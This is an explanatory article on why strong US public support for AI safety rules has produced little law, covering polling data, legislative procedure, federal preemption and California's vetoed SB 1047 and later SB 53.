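# Why public support for AI regulation has produced so little law

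## What an opinion–policy gap is and how it is measured

An opinion–policy gap is the difference between what a majority says it wants and the law in force. For several years, large majorities of Americans have told pollsters they want safety rules for artificial intelligence and slower development. Over the same years, Congress passed no general AI safety law, California's governor vetoed SB 1047 (the best-known state bill on AI safety), and the White House tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Political scientists were measuring such gaps on abortion, schools and health care long before AI became a political issue.

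Much of the dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators usually define the category by the computing power used to train a model. California's 2025 statute, for example, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which excludes nearly all the AI software that ordinary businesses build.

### Congruence and responsiveness

Congruence is a match, at a given time, between the majority's preference and the policy in force. It is easiest to judge when a policy has only two possible outcomes. John Matsusaka, of the University of Southern California, uses the example of capital punishment. A state either allows it or prohibits it, so a majority must prefer one or the other, and the law either matches that preference or does not. Congruence is harder to judge for a tax rate, which can fall anywhere on a scale, so it depends on how far the actual rate is from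 the one people want.

Responsiveness is the degree to which policy moves when opinion differs or changes, whether or not it reaches the majority's position. Matsusaka (2025) sets the two measures side by side in algebra. Let L be what a legislator does and P what the constituents would prefer. Congruence is then any function of L − P that peaks when the difference is zero, such as −|L − P|. Responsiveness is the coefficient β in the regression

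L = α + βP + e

where α is a constant and e is an error term. If β is zero, legislators act without regard to what their constituents prefer. The constant α is where the two measures come apart. If every state set a fine at exactly $5,000 less than its residents wanted, β would be 1, which is perfect responsiveness, and no state would be congruent.

The same thing happens with yes-or-no policies. Suppose that six invented states each consider a rule that AI developers must report serious accidents:

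| State | Residents in favor | Rule in force? | Does the law match the majority? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 44% | No | Yes |
| B | 52% | No | No |
| C | 58% | No | No |
| D | 64% | No | No |
| E | 71% | Yes | Yes |
| F | 79% | Yes | Yes |

Opinion matters here. Support averages 75% in the two states with the rule and about 55% in the four without it. In a linear regression on the six states, every extra ten points of support is associated with a roughly 34-percentage-point higher chance of having the rule. Yet the law matches majority opinion in only three of the six states. The legislatures behave as if a rule needed about two-thirds support to pass.

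Policy can also be congruent without being responsive. All six states might have the rule because of a forty-year-old federal statute, and majorities in all six might happen to like it. Every state would then be congruent, but the rule would stay the same if opinion turned against it.

There is only one Congress, so comparing a national AI poll with federal law measures only congruence on the day of the poll. Studying responsiveness requires tracking federal law over several years, comparing states, or comparing AI with other issues.

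### What the majority wants, and how much it cares

Both measures need a figure for the majority's preference. Most studies take it from polls, but Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, took it from referendums. In 23 states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on a law the legislature has just passed, and a majority can reject it. Referendum voters judge the actual text, whereas pollsters usually ask about the idea of a law and may leave out details that would change someone's mind. Referendum voters have also been through a campaign. Early polls on ballot measures predict the final result poorly, which is some reason to doubt that a poll on an unfamiliar bill shows what people would think after a public debate. However, there are few referendums, and many people do not vote in them. There is no comparable set of referendums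 on frontier AI, so nearly everything known about what the majority wants on it comes from polls.

Polls of this sort record which side people take, but they are much worse at measuring salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters when they judge parties and candidates. Someone may tell pollsters they favor strict AI testing and still choose a senator based on the price of groceries. If most supporters vote this way, a senator who opposes testing loses few votes over it.

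Salience can rise quickly. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, cite exit polls from the November 2026 midterm elections in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That is a high figure for an issue that hardly featured in earlier campaigns, but it is hard to interpret because the question combined AI with data centers, and some of those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

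### How often policy matches the majority

The usual baseline comes from *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), in which Lax and Phillips checked whether the law in each of the 50 states matched majority opinion there on 39 policies. The policies covered eight areas, including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education.

Opinion in each state was hard to measure because a national poll of 1,500 people may contain only a handful from Wyoming, and nobody runs separate polls in every state on 39 questions. Lax and Phillips therefore estimated it using multilevel regression and poststratification. In this method, researchers use national surveys to fit a statistical model that predicts a person's answer from their state and characteristics such as age, sex, race and education. They then weight the predictions by how many people of each type live in each state, according to census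 data. This lets them estimate opinion in every state, including those where pollsters interviewed almost nobody.

Lax and Phillips found that state policy was highly responsive to opinion on the specific policy, even after they controlled for other influences, but was congruent with majority opinion only half the time. Choosing policies at random would match the majority just as often on yes-or-no questions, though it would show no responsiveness. As in the six invented states, more support makes a law more likely, but a bare majority is often not enough.

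Lax and Phillips found higher responsiveness and more frequent congruence on more salient policies. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later study with newer opinion data, confirmed the overall deficit and found that it had shrunk somewhat on seven prominent health and immigration policies. With past policy held constant, states were more likely to change a law to match opinion when the majority was large.

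Matsusaka looked at individual legislators instead of finished policy. He took 33 laws from ten states that later went to a referendum, and compared 4,192 legislators' votes on them with the referendum results in the legislators' districts. Legislators had voted with their district's majority 66% of the time. Citizens had challenged all of these laws, so he treats 66% as a likely lower bound for laws in general. When legislators' ideology conflicted with the view of their district's majority, they voted with their ideology 72% of the time. Close elections, term limits and media attention made no reliable difference.

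The result on media attention seems inconsistent with Lax and Phillips's finding on salience. One possible reason is that Matsusaka's laws had all provoked a petition drive, so even the least prominent were fairly well known, and any effect of obscurity would be hard to detect. But his results also fit a view of elections in which voters choose people who broadly share their outlook, and those people then vote as they see fit. This works tolerably well for voters on abortion or taxes, because a candidate's party is a good guide to the candidate's position. It would work less well on a new issue that does not yet divide the parties clearly.

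Matsusaka's method also leaves out bills that died in committee, an omission that matters for AI. A referendum of this kind can only challenge a law that passed. Lax and Phillips compared opinion with whatever policy was in force, so they counted cases where a legislature had done nothing.

State policy differs from majority opinion about half the time, so a mismatch on AI is not surprising by itself, though Congress may do better or worse than the states. Showing that AI is an unusual case takes more than a poll and the absence of a law. Better evidence would be a gap that lasted for years while a large majority supported regulation and the issue became more salient, because states have tended to close gaps under those conditions.

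### How a US bill becomes law or dies

A bare majority is often not enough to pass a law, partly because of procedure. In Congress a bill normally goes first to a committee, where most bills die without a vote. The leaders of the House and Senate then decide whether it reaches the floor. In September 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were still pressing those leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. A group of House Democrats was asking Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, as CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. In the Senate, opponents can hold up most bills through the filibuster, which takes 60 of the 100 senators to end. After the November 2026 elections the Office of Senator Hickenlooper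 (2026) said Democrats could hold 56 seats in the next Senate, so they would still need Republican votes to end a filibuster. Both chambers must then agree on the same text, and the president can veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill from the new Congress must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. State legislatures work in broadly the same way, mostly without a filibuster and with a governor in place of the president. In California, SB 1047 passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed it.

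Opponents can stop a bill by defeating it at any stage. Suppose that a bill has a 70% chance at each of five stages: a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, then the president's signature. If the chances were independent, it would become law about one time in six. The true odds would be higher because the chances are not independent, since a popular bill does better at every stage. Still, the need to win at every stage explains why political scientists speak of a status quo bias in American lawmaking. Delay can also defeat a bill, because any bill that has not passed when a two-year Congress ends has to start again. In late September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

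The bias toward the status quo can work for or against AI regulation. The country has few specific rules on AI, so the bias mostly works against the majority in the polls. But it has also protected state AI laws from Congress. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws. The Senate rejected it almost unanimously in July, and lawmakers later left similar language out of the annual defense bill (JD Supra, *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption*).

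### Preemption, executive orders and political money

Cruz's moratorium was an attempt at preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, which the Constitution makes supreme when the two conflict. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, where a federal law explicitly overrides state law, from implied preemption, where it does so without explicit language. Preemption can replace state rules with a federal standard, or remove them and put little in their place, and much of the argument over AI bills is about which of these a given proposal would do. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 combined a federal AI framework with a three-year preemption of state AI laws (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

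A president who cannot get a bill through Congress can issue an executive order, which is a written instruction to federal agencies. Sehgal (2026) explained in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, a briefing for Vermont's legislature, that such an order is not a statute, that a later president can revoke it without Congress, and that courts can review whether it stays within the president's constitutional powers. President Trump signed one aimed at state AI laws on December 11, 2025. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* that the order does not itself preempt, repeal or invalidate any of those laws. It directs agencies to work on lawsuits, new guidance and conditions on federal funding. An order can still affect legislation, because a state may well hesitate to pass a law that the Justice Department has promised to challenge.

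Companies can spend money to influence AI policy in two main ways, through lobbying and through super PACs. Lobbying is the attempt to persuade officials directly, usually through paid professionals. A super PAC is a political committee that tries to affect who wins elections. It may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. The threat of its advertising may also influence legislators already in office.

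### Five accounts of the gap

Some observers think public support is shallow, and that many people who approve of a safety rule when a pollster describes it would reconsider after hearing its drawbacks. Others think the preference is real but low in salience, so officials can ignore it without losing votes. A third group blames industry money, arguing that AI companies and their investors block what most people want, much as Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page argued that wealthy interests prevail in American policy generally. A fourth explanation is elite framing, in which politicians, companies and commentators choose which aspect of an issue to emphasize. On this account, officials came to see AI as a matter of innovation or rivalry with China, or misjudged what their own voters thought. Finally, the gap may be ordinary delay as law moves slowly toward the majority view, which would fit Soroka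 and Wlezien's finding, in *Degrees of Democracy*, that policy in Canada, Britain and the United States responds to public preferences.

More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different expectations. If the problem is delay, responsiveness should already be visible while congruence is still low. If the problem is corporate spending, the least law should pass where companies spend the most against it, even on questions that voters care about. If majority support is shallow, it should shrink when people hear opposing arguments. If the gap is due to low salience, it should start to close once AI becomes an issue that decides elections.

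## What Americans tell pollsters about AI rules

In the main national polls of 2025 and 2026, Americans who wanted stricter AI rules outnumbered those who wanted lighter ones by more than two to one. Support is highest for safety testing and disclosure, and somewhat lower for slowing AI development. Most people prefer regulation to a ban when given the choice. Opinion is much more divided on whether Washington or the states should lead and whether to coordinate with other countries.

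Some pollsters draw a random sample from postal addresses, phone numbers or voter files. Others survey volunteers from opt-in online panels and weight the answers to match the population. Random samples are generally more trustworthy, because weighting cannot correct every difference between volunteers and everyone else. Support for AI rules, though, has not been consistently higher or lower in opt-in polls than in random-sample polls.

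### Rules in general

Several pollsters have asked whether the government is doing enough. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a random-dial telephone survey of 1,397 adults on March 19–23, 2026, in which 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI and 13% thought it was. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, in which 65% said the government had done "too little", 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". Annenberg's middle option probably accounts for some of the difference between the two polls, since it suits people with no strong complaint.

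In a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people in October 2026, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 73% of those who used AI every day (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*).

It is easy to say that the government should do more, so poll questions that state a tradeoff are more informative. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a Gallup survey, published in September 2025, that asked such a question. Gallup conducted it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. Given two options, 80% of adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible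 even if that means fewer rules. In the same survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules without saying which ones. The country had few AI rules in 2025, so some of the 80% may have been content with things as they were.

Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters on May 15–18, 2026, and asked which aim should take priority in AI regulation. Protecting the public interest was the choice of 80%, and promoting innovation was the choice of 19%. In the same poll, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address the issue. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of 5,154 adults on an opt-in panel in July 2026 wanted AI "strictly regulated" because of its risks, while 25% favored minimal regulation to promote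 innovation. Some people who put public protection first apparently don't want strict regulation, so 59% is a more cautious estimate of support for strict rules than the 80% from Fox or Gallup.

### Particular measures

The highest figures come from questions about specific safety rules. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) describes a survey of 1,690 adults on June 18–19, 2026. It found the following support:

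- 89% for making AI companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems
- 89% for independent review of those systems before deployment
- 80% for giving the federal government authority to block a system found to pose a risk

The four answers to the disclosure question, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", add up to 100%, so the results include no undecided respondents, which raises the figure for support. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll from the week before, of 1,007 likely voters on opt-in panels, that let people say they were not sure. The institute, a think tank that favors stronger oversight, found that 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13% opposed it. Leaving out the undecided would raise support to about 85%, close to Verasight's results on similar measures.

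Support was lower for some other versions of the idea. A formal review process before release had 65% support and 19% opposition, and federal national-security testing of the most capable models had 59% and 23%. The AI Policy Institute also used forced-choice questions, in which people pick one of two opposed statements. Respondents preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. Those standards would require companies to build in guardrails against the use of AI to make bioweapons and against AI evading human control.

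The institute's highest figure was 86% agreement that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". This result is also one of the least useful to a legislator, because the question did not specify a mechanism. An off switch could mean anything from cutting power to a data center to putting controls on the specialized chips that AI runs on.

People can broadly support these measures without following the policy disputes closely. Verasight asked people whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to determine if a model was safe. Fifty-six percent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

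### Slower development, pauses and superintelligence

The best recent poll on the pace of AI development is by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. The poll surveyed a random sample of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

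In an Economist/YouGov poll from May, 71% of respondents said AI is moving "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half gave that answer.

Most people seem willing to give up some speed in AI development, though someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to slow it down. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters on December 12–15, 2025. About eight in ten preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down. In the same poll, 76% agreed that people need to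 keep up with AI's advance, so many respondents probably wanted a slower AI industry but expected to live with AI anyway. The Ipsos figures come from *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a digest by Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for regulation.

Polls also find majority support for pausing AI development, which goes further than regulating it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported similar support for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative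 Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, defined roughly as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. In a Future of Life Institute poll a year earlier, 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% said that developers should go ahead only after confirming that they can make it safe and controllable, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

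Support for slowing or pausing AI is mostly somewhat weaker than support for safety testing. Most of the figures fall between 64% and 73%, compared with 71% to 89% for testing, disclosure and independent review. The difference is much larger when people have to choose. The AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between mandatory standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe. Respondents preferred standards by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative to the ban was no regulation, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. Most people seem willing to accept a halt if nothing else is available, but only about a fifth prefer it to mandatory standards. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly summarizes its own September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

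The 21% is hard to reconcile with another answer from the same sample, which agreed by 82% to 8% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. This resembles the temporary ban, but it applies to a more extreme technology, and the question did not offer standards as an alternative. Questions that ask people to agree or disagree also tend to draw more agreement than forced choices. The 82% is therefore good evidence that people want control to come first, but weak evidence that they want work on all stronger systems to stop now.

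### Who should write and enforce the rules

Americans distrust AI companies, but most still want them to have a part in making the rules. In the Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall report, where people could choose more than one answer, 54% said the US government should create rules for AI companies and 53% said companies should work together on a shared set. Only 16% would let each company write its own. On safety testing, 72% wanted independent experts to do it, 48% chose the government, and 37% chose each company.

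Independent experts also came first in an October 2026 poll by Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressives on messaging. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 48% of respondents chose independent experts when asked for the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. A new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration got 33%, and AI companies and an international organization each got 21%.

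When people can pick only one regulator, no option comes close to a majority. Balara reports that in the December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. Support is higher for a new agency. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, but people who like that idea may disagree about what the agency should do.

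#### States or Washington

Polls on preemption seem at first to conflict with polls on who should lead. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 52% wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to take the lead on AI. Yet every poll on stopping states from regulating AI has found more opponents than supporters:

- In May 2025, nearly three in five likely voters opposed a moratorium on state AI regulation, including half of Republicans. Echelon Insights ran this poll for Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns to protect children online.
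- In November 2025, 57% opposed and 19% supported using the annual defense bill to block state AI laws. YouGov ran this one for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group.
- In June 2026, only 16% of the AI Policy Institute's sample would bar states from regulating AI.

Public Citizen summarizes the first two of these. The June 2026 poll helps reconcile them with the Annenberg result because it offered a middle position, which was to let states regulate AI until Congress passes a federal law. Half of voters chose it, and it was the most popular choice among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Another 20% would let states set their own rules with no such end point, and 14% were unsure.

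About two-thirds of respondents might accept federal rules in place of state ones, counting both those who would bar states from acting now and those who would let them act only until Congress does. So the 16% figure does not mean that the public would reject any federal law that overrode state laws. Most people oppose removing state rules before Congress has replaced them. It is unclear from the polls how voters would judge a compromise such as the June 2026 House draft, which paired a federal framework with a three-year preemption. Much would presumably depend on how strong the federal rules were.

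#### Other countries

The public is almost evenly split on international coordination, at least when a pollster offers only two options. In Fox News's May 2026 poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, while six in ten Republicans chose independence.

The split looks smaller when the partners are allies. Gallup asked how the country should develop AI technology, and 42% favored working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of close allies and 14% alone. Even among Republicans, only 19% preferred working alone. The AI Policy Institute found that 55% supported coordinating with allies on standards and 26% opposed it. Fox asked about "other countries," which could include China, and that may be why so many more Republicans in its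 poll preferred to act independently.

### Party, age and the 2024 vote

Majorities of both parties favor more regulation, but the gap between them varies a great deal from question to question:

| Survey | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |
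| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | Government is doing too little to regulate AI | 86% | 68% | 18 |
| Navigator Research | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | Maintain safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Fox News | Protecting the public comes before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Rutgers | Regulate AI strictly | 62% | 57% | 5 |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards over no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 |

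Republicans and Democrats differ little on what the rules should be and more on whether the government is doing enough. One likely reason is that Republicans who say the government is doing too little are criticizing a Republican administration. A CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults on May 13–15, 2026, fits this explanation. While 67% of respondents doubted that US government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately, 52% of Republicans thought it would, compared with 20% of Democrats. Slowing AI down may have become partisan in a similar way, since President Trump has opposed it.

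Control of the White House cannot fully explain the gap between the parties on AI regulation. In September 2024, under a Democratic president, YouGov found that 83% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 66% of Donald Trump's wanted more regulation of the AI industry. Democrats also seem to favor regulation more in general. Even so, AI divides the parties less than most issues do. The Annenberg researchers asked whether Harris would have handled eight policy areas better than Trump, and the gap between the parties was smallest on AI regulation.

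Differences by 2024 vote are similar. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 89% of Harris voters and 84% of Trump voters wanted the off switch, as did 76% of those who voted for someone else or stayed home. Trump voters were less sure about preemption. In the November 2025 YouGov poll, 43% of them opposed blocking state AI laws through the defense bill and 25% supported it, leaving about a third with no view. 70% of Harris voters opposed it.

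Age has a less consistent effect. Older people are keener on regulation. Fox News found that 88% of voters aged 65 and over put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 66% of those under 30. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 50% of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required federal review to a voluntary process, compared with 65% of all voters. But younger people are more concerned about the pace of AI. Ortutay and Sanders report this of people under 30 compared with those 60 and over, and in the December 2025 Fox News poll the youngest voters were more likely than the oldest to favor a slower pace. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 81% of Generation Z said AI would reduce the number of jobs, more than any older generation. Young adults may be worried about AI but doubtful that government is the answer.

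### The trend since 2023

Demand for regulation has grown in three separate polling series, though each is fairly short. YouGov found in September 2024 that 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, the highest share for any of the 40 industries in the survey and 15 points more than in a similar poll a year earlier. The share telling Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, slightly more than sampling error could produce. Navigator Research found that 66% wanted more regulation in October 2026, up six points since December 2025.

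Opinion on the speed of AI has probably changed less. In 2023 about 49% of respondents to the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey said AI development was too fast, according to Humanist Perspectives. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it too slow and 19% were uncertain. In 2026 AP-NORC found 64% saying "too fast", but almost everyone in its poll gave one of the three substantive answers. Without the uncertain respondents, the 2023 figure for "too fast" is about 60%, so much of the apparent increase may come from people making up their minds, or from AP-NORC giving them less opportunity to say they were unsure.

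Growing dislike of AI does not fully explain the rising demand for rules. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes toward AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. The 15-point jump in support for regulation that YouGov measured came before that cooling.

### Polls by groups that campaign for regulation

Several of these polls come from organizations with a stake in the result. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute want stronger controls on advanced AI, and Common Sense Media wants to protect children from AI products. The September 2026 poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast was conducted for a new group launched by Alex Bores. Gold describes Bores as a top target of the AI industry during his failed run for Congress.

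On comparable questions, their results are not consistently higher than those of other pollsters. The AI Policy Institute found that people preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. Gallup, whose partner was a group focused on American competitiveness, found that they preferred rules to speed by 80% to 9%. Bores's group found fewer people saying that AI was moving too fast than AP-NORC or YouGov did. The Future of Life Institute found 64% against developing superhuman AI before it is proven safe, slightly more than the 58% Bryson Gillette found against building it at all, and the first question was easier to agree with. The answer options have affected the results more than who sponsored the poll.

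Public opinion on preemption is harder to check because all three polls on it had sponsors that favored AI rules or state authority over AI. But the sponsors differ politically, and the margins are wide enough that a modest bias would not reverse the result. A neutral poll that described a specific federal bill would still be better evidence than any of these three.

The sponsors' influence is easier to see in how they describe the results. Public Citizen writes that voters in both parties "support aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI", although only about a fifth of the AI Policy Institute's sample preferred a ban to standards. The Future of Life Institute released its survey alongside a public call to prohibit superintelligence. Only 5% of respondents supported fast, unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence",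 counting everyone who did not choose that answer as an opponent.

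## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

States have gone further than Congress toward the AI rules that majorities support in polls. Since California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, California, New York and Illinois have enacted weaker laws on the same subject. These laws require companies to disclose how they manage risk but omit the vetoed bill's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

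### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing. It also covered versions of those models that a company had fine-tuned (trained further) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A startup that built an app on someone else's model would normally have had no duties under the bill.

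The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before training a covered model, developers would have had to protect it against theft and write a safety and security protocol explaining how they would test for critical harm and when they would shut the model down. They would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and let the attorney general see the full one.

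The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and operation of all copies of the model that it controlled. A company that released a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) for anyone to download did not have to be able to shut down other people's copies.

Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained, but it left that judgment to the developer and required no state license. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

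Under the broad whistleblower section, a developer could not stop employees from telling the attorney general or the labor commissioner about a violation or an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or retaliate if they did. The section also protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

The attorney general could sue over any violation and ask a court to order the developer to comply. The court could fine the developer only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, that would have been $20 million and $60 million.

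Some of these limits came from amendments that LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates to August 19 and 22. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division but kept a nine-member board. The amendments also removed the threat of perjury charges for false compliance statements and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, while earlier drafts had required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.

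### The votes and the veto

The Senate had passed an early version by 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The final text passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 on August 28 and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Opposition had grown in the Senate, but the bill still had comfortable majorities in both chambers.

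Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, immediately contrasted the veto with the bill's popularity in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024).

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". His main objection to the bill was that it selected models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

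He also objected that the bill's standards did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that they were strict for "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about AI's capabilities and could keep pace with the technology. He also worried about innovation, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

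### Size, use and adaptability

The objection that regulation should depend on how a model is used is weak for the harms that SB 1047 covered. A law about biased hiring software can sensibly depend on use, because the same software does no such harm when it sorts photographs. But if a general-purpose model can help someone make a biological weapon, the danger exists whatever most customers use it for. Only the developer can test for that ability before anyone else has access to the model. The amount of computing power used in training is a crude guide to which models need testing, but a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

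Newsom's objection about smaller models was stronger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so any fixed threshold will eventually miss dangerous models. The bill partly dealt with this by requiring a state agency to update the computing threshold every year from 2027. But the agency could not change the $100 million minimum training cost, which rose only with inflation. The bill would not have covered an equally dangerous model that cost $80 million to train, whatever computing threshold the agency chose. An amendment lowering the minimum could have fixed this flaw. The flaw was also a reason to cover more models, but the veto left California with no frontier AI law.

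A year later, Newsom signed SB 53. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), selects models by the same computing threshold as SB 1047, with no separate tests for high-risk settings or sensitive data. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller models might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that it might then need to pass another law. SB 53 is also harder to adapt than SB 1047 in one respect, because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions to the legislature, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency change the threshold by regulation.

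Newsom's two decisions may be consistent. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so it matters less if the threshold covers a harmless model. By then he also had a report from a working group on frontier AI, and the legislature cited that report in the new law. Still, the new law kept the threshold and dropped most of the stricter duties, which suggests that he objected more to those duties and the liability attached to them than to using size as a test.

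### Why the legislature did not override

Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 54 of 80 members in the Assembly and 27 of 40 in the Senate. The Senate vote on the final bill had met that threshold. The Assembly vote was six short, but around 16 members had not voted, so an override was possible.

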